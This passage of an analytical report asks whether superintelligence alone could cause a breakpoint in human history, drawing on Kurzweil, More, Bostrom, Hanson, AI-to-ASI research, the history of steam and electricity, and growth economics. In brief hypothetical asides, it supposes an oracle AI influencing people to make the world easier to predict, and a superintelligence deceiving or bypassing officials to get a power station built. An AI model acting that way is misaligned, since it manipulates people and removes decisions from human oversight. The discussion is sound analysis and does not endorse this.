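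More also doubted that the superintelligence would be a separate machine. He thought it more likely to emerge from computer networks and their users together, or from ever closer links between brains and computers, with biology helping at the start. If so, the superintelligence would partly consist of the people it changes, and it would be hard to say that either caused the other.

Kurzweil expected superintelligent machines to arrive years before the singularity. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person, in 2029, and that machines would surpass human intelligence very quickly after matching it. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not immediately alter human identity. Biotechnology, nanotechnology, virtual reality and several other technologies still had to mature, so he dated the singularity to about 2045.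 He also disliked More's phrase "the remaining human future" and preferred to call what came afterwards "post biological", because he thought people could leave their biology behind and still be human.

In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue for which he wrote both the questions and the answers, Kurzweil (2005) describes a future in which machines far surpass human intelligence and people merge with them through tiny robots in their bodies and brains. He calls this "just the precursor" to the singularity, which he says comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress.

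This definition is a problem for the view that the break is a change in human beings, because it refers to people who have not changed. Machines could outpace those people without anyone merging with them. Kurzweil expects a merger and describes the events of 2045 as a transformation in human capability, but his criterion for recognising the singularity does not require a merger.

On Ray Kurzweil's figures, even a very demanding kind of superintelligence could exist for years before the breakpoint, which he called the singularity. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy about a thousand times the computing power of a human brain by 2030. At that price $1 million would buy the power of a million brains, so a system that outdoes large organisations of experts might exist by then. Yet he dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful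 as all human intelligence in 2005.

Part of Kurzweil's timetable has already failed. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, overcoming most major diseases and dramatically slowing ageing, and he expected nanotechnology to provide cheap tabletop factories in the 2020s. At the end of 2026 ageing had not slowed dramatically and nobody owned such a factory, while machine intelligence had kept much closer to his schedule. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes More criticising this kind of forecast. He found the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seems to assume that all the technologies take off at the same pace. He expected a series of surges, each of which might trail off.

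If superintelligence arrives soon, people's bodies and brains will still be much as they were in 2005. Kurzweil's followers can still say that the real break lies ahead, when humans merge with machines. But that merger would then be something the machines probably had to help invent, rather than a parallel development that matured at about the same time. This brings the merger view much closer to Good's idea of the last invention.

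### Is it only a dispute about a word?

Suppose that in 2060 machines do all the science, run most companies and settle most questions of government, while people still grow old and die in their eighties. By the four tests, there has been a break in who decides, and probably in pace and foresight too, but ageing and death have not changed. Someone who takes the breakpoint to be the AI singularity would say that it has happened, while someone who takes it to be the posthuman transition would say that it has not. The two might agree on every fact about this world and disagree only about what to call the breakpoint.

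A confusion between two ideas helps to keep the argument going. Replying to a reader, the writer Kevin Kelly agreed that the older idea of a singularity was a phase transition, and that people had mixed it up with the intelligence explosion, which was supposed to bring it about. He admitted he had done so himself.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the deep disagreements over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. If this is right, two people could know the same facts about a superintelligence and still disagree about whether it was a breakpoint in history.

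Two real disagreements remain even if we drop the word "breakpoint". One is about how soon a superintelligence could end ageing, which is a question of biology that no definition can settle. If it could do so within ten years of its arrival, the posthuman transition would follow so closely that it would hardly matter which of the two events the period was named after. If ageing proved hard to end, the transition might come a century later or never.

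The other disagreement is over whether people become part of the intelligence that runs the world, as in Kurzweil's version, or stay outside it, as in Moravec's. People who joined it would have much less to fear from it, just as a gorilla that could become a person would have much less to fear from people. Whether everyone, or anyone, could join is a factual question, and the answer would matter enormously to those alive at the time.

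The choice of definition can also affect what people do in the meantime. Max More worried about people who treat the singularity as salvation that other people's work will deliver. He knew of advocates of very long life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died.

### A superintelligence that has to work with others

More's argument about partners is older than his three definitions. In 1998 he took part in the discussion of Vinge's essay in which Hanson and Bostrom also made their objections. He attacked the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that once it existed, everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

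More disputed the assumption of a quick ascent, arguing that speeding up a human-level mind doesn't make it much better at thinking. It would still have a limited imagination and still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Plenty of human-level minds already existed, including people who studied intelligence for a living, and they had not raised intelligence to a higher level. He thought a few very fast minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but he did not expect even these to amount to a radical discontinuity.

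Max More doubted that superintelligence would change everything at once. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but he didn't think he could then change the world single-handedly. He would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and for the most part he would have to work at their pace. As superintelligences joined the economy, they would gradually speed up the rest of it. So even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would be continuous. More thought that how fast these effects came would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His view seems not to have changed much since, judging by the title of an August 2025 essay on his site *Extropic Thoughts*, "The Non-Singular Singularity".

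The assumption of a lone superintelligence has held up worse than the rest of this argument. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital mind can be copied exactly, memories included, and that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. A company that wanted twenty times as many artificial researchers could perhaps have them within hours, by taking computers away from other work. Money and cooperation also look less scarce now that companies compete to sell AI systems to as many customers as they can find. In 1998 a superintelligence might have arrived without copies, money or cooperation following, but by 2026 these looked more like background conditions that could be taken for granted.

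The slow pace of the rest of society is harder to dismiss. In the 2002 discussion, More said that different parts of technology and society advance at different rates, and that the slower parts hold back the faster. Kurzweil agreed that the rates differ but not that the slower parts hold back the faster. He replied that some people still plough with oxen, and that this has not slowed Intel's chip designers at all. That's true, but Intel doesn't need anything from those farmers. It does need electricity, pure silicon and permission to build, and a delay in any of these would slow it. Slow sectors would therefore hold back a superintelligence only if they supply something it can't do without.

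Vinge's reply to More added little. He agreed that a slow transition would be much safer and said he hoped for one, but he still expected an extremely fast one because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. He gave a better answer to another participant, who had argued that superhuman beings would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical necessities. Vinge found it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. More could accept this and still be right if "soon" meant fifty years, and neither offered an estimate.

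### Thinking without making, and making without thinking

In 1998, Bostrom imagined superintelligence and nanotechnology each without the other to see which mattered more. By nanotechnology he meant machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule. He thought that either technology would lead to the other fairly soon, so the question was what would happen before the second arrived.

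With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no singularity. People would own a machine that could make almost anything, but they would still have to design what it made. Designing a complex medical instrument down to the last molecule is an enormous job, and he supposed it would take several years for the new machines to produce most goods. Vinge agreed, and expected the tools and design problems to become so complex that overall progress would level off.

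Bostrom thought that there might still be a singularity with superintelligence alone. The wildest possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, would not happen, but important features of the world could become radically different in a very short time.

The comparison partly favours those who think superintelligence would be enough by itself. If Bostrom was right, superhuman design without the ability to make things is worth much more than the ability to make things without superhuman design. But his case for the value of superhuman design alone has a weakness. He found a rapid break especially plausible if we count intelligent processing and conscious experience among the important features of the world. A computer centre full of superhuman minds would then be a radical change even if nothing happened outside the building. It might be one morally, but it would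 not change the conditions of human life, as a breakpoint in human history must.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers expect

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein and colleagues, makes the modern argument closest to More's, though more cautiously than either side might like. The paper expects a series of transformative changes rather than a single step, but by a single step it means the introduction of human-level AGI. It does not compare the series with a single step caused by superintelligence, and it expects a series partly because AI may keep improving after AGI.

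A series of changes can be a single breakpoint if the changes come close enough together. Five great transformations would look like ordinary history if they were spread over three centuries, but like one upheaval to people who lived through all five within fifteen years. If superintelligence had caused all five in that time, it would be odd not to credit it with the upheaval just because the changes did not happen all at once.

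The paper also lists seven bottlenecks that might delay superintelligence. The last column of the table, on whether each bottleneck would also limit a superintelligence that already existed, goes beyond the paper's claims.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow the approach to superintelligence | Would it still matter afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Only where new data must come from slow experiments |
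| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips, energy and building sites can't keep growing fast enough | Yes, because copies need computers and new industries need materials |
| Neural networks | Today's methods may never reach AGI | No |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Yes, in every science |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones | Perhaps, if the superintelligence is a crowd of human-level systems |
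| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to measure general ability far above the human level | Yes, because people would struggle to check its work |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public anger or regulation hold back development | Yes, because people could restrict its use as well |

Most of the obstacles would remain in some form, which is a point in More's favour. But the authors regard each one as an open question and give reasons it might turn out to be minor. One obstacle is that research gets harder, but they note that a company could match the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind chips within weeks by running more artificial researchers.

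That answer applies only to thinking. The paper describes a separate "Embodied Bottleneck", which is that new ideas about the physical world have to be tested there, and the tests can't be rushed. Chemical reactions have their own rates, heavy things are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely for very long. The paper's sample of recent AI achievements fits this pattern. It includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, and the translation of a half-million-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Almost all of the achievements are in mathematics and software, where the system can work almost alone. The exception is a search for new uses for existing drugs, in which the AI supplies hypotheses that people then have to test on patients.

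The paper also suggests that the break might come before superintelligence. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, a rate the paper treats as conservative, then work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then buy what only the richest laboratories can afford now. The paper calls this "Cognitive Industrialization" and compares it with the arrival of mechanical industry. It would happen even if the best systems never improved again, so cheap, merely able machines might transform the economy before superintelligent ones exist. The paper adds that the savings could be smaller in practice, for example because competition pushes everyone to keep buying the most expensive models.

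### A machine that nobody uses

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, seals it in a computer with no outside connection and never asks it anything. This would not change how people live, what they decide or what they can foresee. So the existence of a superintelligence, taken literally, is not enough for a breakpoint.

Vinge and Good took it for granted that a superintelligent machine would do something, so pointing out that an idle one would change nothing is a weak objection to them. The useful question is how safe their assumption was.

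The assumption looks less safe in a slightly different case. Genewein and colleagues observe that people given a superintelligence would not recognise it if they gave it only mundane tasks. A firm might use one to answer customers' letters for years. Or the machine might be what researchers call an oracle, which answers questions and has no goals of its own. It could produce a workable design for a fusion reactor, and the government could leave the design unused.

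Prolonged neglect is unlikely because every owner of a superintelligence would have to neglect it, and any owner who didn't would gain a large advantage over the rest. Genewein and colleagues also expect economic pressure to push developers towards systems that act with less and less human supervision. An oracle may not stay passive either. If its only aim is to predict accurately, it has an incentive to influence people so that their questions and the world become easier to predict.

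In a world of rival companies and states, somebody would almost certainly use a superintelligence for something. But using it to write letters, using it to design reactors and putting it in charge of the energy ministry are very different decisions, and competition makes the first much more certain than the last.

### A posthuman transition without the machine

If medicine ended ageing and genetic treatment made every newborn far more intelligent, that would be a break in the human condition on almost any account, even if no machine ever surpassed people. If everyone shared in these changes, people would also still make the decisions, so the world might have a breakpoint without any loss of human control.

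In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a few people sleep through the singularity and wake to an Earth with no human life on it. Hal Finney, another participant in the 1998 discussion, judged from clues in the story that advanced AI had not been the cause. People seemed to have been linking themselves together through a technology like telepathy, and to have been on the way to forming a single superhuman mind. Vinge's 1993 essay keeps the same possibility open, since it includes routes to superhuman intelligence through biology and through close links with computers.

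A posthuman transition without superintelligence would show only that superintelligent machines are not necessary for a breakpoint, and would leave open whether they are sufficient. It might also be much slower than it sounds. Children with enhanced minds would need twenty years or more to grow up before they could improve on the treatment that produced them, so a biological version of Good's feedback loop would complete about four cycles in a century. Even if ageing were cured tomorrow, a forty-year-old would notice little in the first five years, and the strain on pensions, inheritance and careers would build up over decades. And if Bostrom and Vinge were right that unaided people could not manage complex design even when they could build anything, the work of rebuilding the human body might stall. Such a transition is conceivable, but it is less clear that it would happen quickly enough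 to be a breakpoint.

### Could a superintelligence build its own partners?

The obvious answer to More is that a superintelligence would supply whatever it lacked. Bostrom thought it should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" beyond the intelligence explosion itself. If a superintelligence brings these about, they are among its effects rather than separate causes, and it would be enough by itself to produce the breakpoint.

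This answer works well when the missing thing is an invention. If capable robots don't exist because nobody knows how to design them, a system that outperforms whole research fields should be able to work out how, provided that physics allows such robots.

The answer also works for physical things, but with a delay. People and existing machines would have to build the first robot factory, and somebody would have to pay for the work. In 1998 More half conceded this, writing that physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics appeared before superintelligence did. If the delay were ten years, superintelligence would still have been enough by itself, and the breakpoint would have started slowly. But over a century, so many other causes could contribute that we could no longer attribute the breakpoint to superintelligence.

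The answer is weakest when the other thing a superintelligence needs is somebody's agreement. A superintelligence can design a power station, but a planning authority decides whether anyone may build it. If the machine persuaded the officials with honest reasons and they were free to refuse, their choice would still be one of the causes of what followed. But it could also deceive or bypass them. That would take the decision out of human hands, so the world would meet the test of who decides before the power station was running. Whether a superintelligence would do this depends on its goals and on how its builders had constrained it.

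People also have to make some choices before a superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a superintelligence with the right aims could solve some of the great problems that rapid progress would create, but not all of them. Some would arise before it existed. They include agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that people can't leave to it. A government that already controls a superintelligence has much less reason to sign such an agreement than one still unsure whether it will win the race.

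## Was any earlier breakpoint the work of a single invention?

More's claim that a superintelligence would need partners is partly a claim about inventions in general, so we can test it against history. If some earlier invention remade human life without much help, a superintelligence plausibly could too. If none did, anyone who thinks superintelligence would be enough by itself has to explain why it would be an exception. The usual candidates for earlier breakpoints are the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution.

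### Three speeds of growth

Robin Hanson treated both as events of the same kind. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled the output of the whole human economy over two million years. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, so he used population estimates for the distant past, assuming that people lived close to subsistence and that more output meant more people. The economy seemed to have grown in three modes, each with its own steady doubling time.

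| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The surprisingly late date for industry comes from the way Hanson combined the modes. If x is the output of the older mode and y that of the newer one, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a equals 1, the two outputs add up. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson thinks the values differ because farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for the factories and factories made better farm tools.

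Farming output doubled about 246 times as fast as foraging output, and industrial output about 144 times as fast as farming output. If a fourth mode sped up growth by similar factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted it was hard to see how this could happen, but pointed out that similar forecasts before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic.

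### How much can three modes prove?

Three modes contain only two transitions, which form a pattern of sorts but are weak evidence for predicting a third. In another abstract of the same paper, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

The pattern has also predicted dates poorly. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as either of the earlier two, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The model's growth rate for our own time also looks too high. When two modes are equal in size, the formula makes total growth the average of their two rates, which gives between 5% and 6% a year around 2020. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 2000.

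The figures for early history may be too poor to support any model. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced one influential set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He was testing a rival theory, that growth has sped up continuously since the start of farming, and found that a one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well. In a thread under the paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better anyway because it has more numbers to adjust, and that it fits the data after 1500 terribly. David Roodman, who had built a model of continuous acceleration himself, doubted in the same thread that with such bad data "fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

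If growth sped up continuously, no single invention caused a break, because each improvement helped to pay for the next. If growth jumped, something must have set off the jump. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that a few exceedingly rare innovations "suddenly change everything", and that one of these led to agriculture and another to industry. He doesn't name the one behind industry, but in 1998 he tentatively suggested a new way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since 1750. That would be an institution that many people built over generations. He also suggested that a new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In that case, those conditions matter at least as much as the innovation that sets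 off the jump.

Farming changed the human condition more than any machine has, but very slowly. Hanson allows a few millennia for the transition. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, writes that people who gave up foraging for grain became shorter, sicker and more unequal, and that until about 1500 better technology led to more people instead of better lives. Scholars still disagree about why people took up farming, and Weisdorf (2003) surveys the main theories in *From Foraging to Farming*. The transition was too slow to be a breakpoint, since it took a hundred generations, and nobody can identify a single invention that caused it.

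### What steam did alone

The industrial revolution is the better candidate, since it took a couple of centuries instead of several millennia and the steam engine is the obvious invention to credit for it.

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. It burned so much coal that it made little sense anywhere except at a mine, where coal was almost free. Steam by itself therefore let Britain dig deeper mines. James Watt patented a design that used far less coal in 1769, and in the 1780s he made engines that could turn a wheel to drive other machines.

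Factories existed before steam powered them. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, opened in 1771, ran on water. Neither his spinning machines nor his way of organising hundreds of workers under one roof depended on steam. Steam later let owners build mills away from rivers, and coal made this affordable, since no forest could have supplied enough fuel.

Trade and law contributed too. Cotton doesn't grow in Britain, so the mills depended on ships, foreign customers and plantations in the Americas where enslaved people picked the crop. Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, which rewarded his investors but held back rival engineers. Canal and railway companies needed acts of Parliament to force landowners to sell. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine.

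Ordinary lives changed later still. Parliament appointed the first factory inspectors in 1833, and most Britons did not live in towns until about 1851. Historians still disagree about whether the average British worker's living standards had risen much before the 1840s. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, concludes that industrialisation came in waves, within political and resource limits, and that institutions shape the results of such a change more than the technology does. He mostly asserts these claims without demonstrating them, but the dates fit his claim about waves.

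Britain already had coal, courts and merchants in 1712, so by the standard this report uses for superintelligence, the need for them doesn't count against the claim that steam alone caused the industrial revolution. But Watt's improvements, the spinning machines and the railway acts were all still to come, and any of them might have come much later or somewhere else. The industrial revolution has a good claim to be a breakpoint, at least in pace and in the human condition, but the steam engine was not enough to cause it by itself.

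### Forty years of electric motors

Electricity is a clearer test because its dates are better known and the invention was useful almost at once. The economic historian Paul David studied it to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. His *Computer and Dynamo* describes both machines as "general purpose engines", around which a whole economy gradually takes shape.

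Edison's lamp dates from 1879, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts the first use of an electric motor to drive factory machinery at about 1883. In 1900, electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to David's figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the factory share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

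The layout of factories in the 1890s helps explain the delay. A steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine and left everything else alone. In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Later, factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor. Owners couldn't get rid of the shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings, or arrange the machines in the order of the work until every machine had its own motor.

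Most owners had a good reason to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose an old mill costs $100 a day to run, and a new electric one would cost $70 a day plus $40 a day in loan repayments. The new mill is the better design, but replacing the old one before it wore out would lose the owner $10 a day. David and Wright think this was the main reason electrification started slowly.

The change also needed cheap power and different relations between firms and workers. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 as large regional companies replaced small local plants, partly because political changes had freed power companies from regulation by town governments. At about the same time, the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Firms became choosier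 about hiring and tried harder to keep their workers.

For some three decades before the 1920s, American manufacturing had increased its output relative to its labour and capital by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 the increase was more than 5% a year. David and Wright say that technology alone can't adequately explain this surge, because changes in the labour market also contributed and were largely independent of electric power. Electricity was therefore only one cause of the surge, which came about forty years after the first factory motor.

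### Changes that did not have to wait

Makrehchi lists seven events that came closest to being singularities, from the invention of writing to the internet. He concludes that none truly was one, because new rules and institutions eventually absorbed the shock. That depends on whose institutions we mean. One of his seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. But the Aztec state did not absorb the shock. Spanish soldiers landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell about two years later, in 1521, which completely changed who made decisions for its inhabitants.

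The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs had no single cause. The Spaniards brought ships, steel, horses and smallpox, and they had thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. But the conquest could happen before anyone became more productive or rebuilt a factory.

The atomic bomb comes closer to being a single invention with an immediate effect. The United States tested one in July 1945 and destroyed two cities with the next two within a month. One government could use it, so it didn't have to spread through an economy first. It gave a few people the power to destroy cities, but it was not a breakpoint by most of the four tests, because everyday life elsewhere went on much as before and people still made the decisions.

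The long lags of steam and electricity are therefore typical of inventions that have little effect until thousands of separate owners adopt them. A superintelligence that works for every firm in the world might be similarly slow to have an effect, while one that works for a single government, or for itself, might have one quickly, as the atomic bomb did.

### Is history really speeding up?

Eric Chaisson compares energy flows across the whole history of the universe, so he would find even a list of breakpoints that starts with farming too short. In his chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, he reports that human brains, societies and technical devices now have broadly comparable scores on his energy measure. He sees no reason why whatever comes after humans and their devices should matter more than the complex systems that emerged before them.

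Chaisson's measure, energy flow, is a poor guide here because a data centre would use about the same power whether its chips were running a superintelligence or rendering animation. His earlier transitions, such as the formation of stars, didn't involve inventions, so they don't show how much one invention can do.

In the same collection, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber observes that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to have shrunk exponentially, as if they would reach zero within a few decades. He asks whether this pattern is only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

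The apparent speeding up of history could easily be an effect of how people remember events. Suppose people remember one great event from about a year ago, one from two years ago, one from four, one from eight, and so on. The gaps between events then halve at each step towards the present and seem to approach zero about now. People who remembered events this way in 1500 or 300 BC would have seen the same pattern, whatever had actually happened. Makrehchi's list has some of this shape, since six of its seven events fall within the last seven hundred years.

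Schmidhuber's suspicion weakens any argument that rests on a list of milestones. It weakens the case for the industrial revolution much less, because memory can't explain why output now doubles in a few decades when it once took centuries. But that leaves only one well-documented acceleration, and we can't extrapolate much from one.

### An invention that could do the rebuilding

Steam engines and electric motors could not redesign factories, so people had to do it. This took decades because they had to work out the details for each kind of plant and train architects and engineers in the new approach. On this view, the lag in the historical record mostly reflects how slowly people think, learn and teach one another. A superintelligence could design the new factory for every site at once and copy whatever it learned at one site to all the others the same day.

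A superintelligence could also shorten the wait for old equipment to wear out. How long people keep old equipment depends on how much better the new equipment is, and a superintelligence could design better equipment than people could in 1900. In the example of the mill, the owner keeps the old building because the new one would save only $30 a day and cost $40. If a better design saved $70 a day for the same $40, replacing a working mill would pay immediately.

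Hanson gives an economic version of this reply in the IEEE Spectrum article. He accepts that machines have taken over human work for centuries without causing explosive growth. He thinks this is because automating some tasks made the rest more valuable. Cheap mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of stable hands but raised the pay of car designers. He compares the tasks that people still do best to high ground, and machine ability to a rising sea. Machines take over tasks gradually for a long time, but if many of the remaining tasks lie at about the same height, a small further improvement would let machines take over all of them.

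At that point machines could replace workers in general instead of just helping them. Hanson expects growth to speed up because firms can make machine workers much faster than parents can raise children, the cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and heavier use would lead to faster improvements. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines would replace the largest input to production. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very well for labour, because machines then produce the output that pays for more machines. A mill owner in 1900 could spend his profits on more motors, but he still had to find people to work beside them.

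This reply is largely right about design and training, so we can't simply assume that superintelligence would take forty years, as the electric motor did. The reply is weaker where change depended on consent. Electric companies could not expand until the politics changed, and a brilliant plan for a regional power network would not have made a town council give up its powers any sooner.

The reply also changes the precedent, because if a superintelligence is more like the people who built the steam engine than like the engine, it should be compared with the arrival of human beings. On Hanson's figures, our ancestors then spent nearly two million years as foragers, and their population doubled only every 224,000 years. Machines would start with knowledge that those ancestors lacked, which is a good reason to expect them to change the world faster, but their best precedent would still be the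 slowest one.

### Two ways to read the same past

People who know all these facts still disagree about what they imply for AI. Fisher and Severini see the dispute as mainly about history. They divide its participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Some transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while others think it is only likely.

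Kurzweil belongs to the first group. He accepts that each technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic can look at the same technologies and notice mainly that each one levelled off. Neither reading requires knowing how AI works, which is why Fisher and Severini want to count people other than computer scientists as experts on the question. An economic historian who has studied why mill owners kept their steam engines may have as much to contribute as an engineer.

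They probably overstate how much of the dispute is about history. Part of it is about the machines themselves. For example, we could find out whether a machine can refit a factory without waiting for people by watching one try. But they are right that people can easily mistake a pattern from one period for a law. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output had been doubling and turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

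## How fast could greater intelligence change the material world?

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend four of them thinking and six waiting for cells to grow, patients to take the drug, and engineers to build the apparatus. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would finish in six years, 1.67 times as fast. If it also halved the waiting, it would finish in three years, 3.3 times as fast as the researchers.

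Once thinking takes no time, greater intelligence can speed up the project only by shortening the wait. To make it ten times as fast, the machine would have to cut the waiting from six years to one. It might achieve part of that reduction. Suppose the six years consist of three consecutive two-year experiments, and better reasoning from existing data would show that the first two are unnecessary. The project would then take two years. But if the second experiment depends on a fact that only the first can reveal, both are still necessary.

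### When half the work is free

Economists apply similar arithmetic to whole economies. In a simple model, an economy consists of many equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly among them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, the tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless without right ones. At 1 or above, no task is essential, because enough of the others can replace it.

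At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, or 1 divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is the amount of task i. Average speed works the same way. A driver who covers half the road instantly still needs half the usual time for the rest, so the average speed only doubles.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
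|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Moving workers helps because when half of all tasks become free, the people who did them can double the number working on the other half. If only a tenth of the tasks remain, the number working on them can rise tenfold. Only full automation removes the ceiling, but a ceiling can be too high to matter. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold, so a machine that made 90% of tasks free within a decade would cause an enormous upheaval even though the last 10% still limited output.

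Every finite gain in the table is a one-time increase in output, which Robin Hanson distinguished in 1998 from a faster rate of growth. Cheaper thinking raises world output by lowering the cost of some kinds of production, but output won't necessarily grow faster afterwards. If half of all tasks became free over twenty years and the workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would grow by about 7% a year during those years, then return to its old growth rate from a higher level. For growth to stay faster, the machines would have to keep improving the remaining tasks or keep taking over more of them.

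### Weak links in the American economy

Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who points out that the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s; this has not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

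Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

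They then suppose that machines do half of all human work, the half that a person could do remotely at a computer, with infinite productivity. This work earns about a third of national income. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 18%. It would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly. The 18% also assumes that the people who did this work don't move to other tasks. If they all moved and were as good at the new work as those already doing it, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%, which is still surprisingly small given infinite productivity in half of all work.

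But the calculation leaves out inventions that the extra thinking might produce. A superintelligence that designed good robots would reduce the number of tasks that only people can do, which would have a much bigger effect. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks did, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is half a percent a year.

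The historical evidence behind these simulations is weaker than the theory. To measure how quickly American firms had automated their tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic measurement". They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

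Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. This objection has some force here, because the simulations let automation spread gradually from its historical path, whereas a superintelligence would by definition already be better than people at nearly all thinking. We need to know which weak links would remain once such a machine existed.

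Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably go on doing some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, sitting up with a confused patient who has dementia, and playing professional sport. A superintelligence would affect these tasks very differently, because rewiring needs a dexterous robot, which is an engineering problem, while sport will need people for as long as spectators want to watch them. If energy, food and medicine were almost free, but the need for human athletes held down the growth figures, most people would still say that the terms of life had changed. Weak links limit measured output, which is not one of the four tests of a breakpoint.

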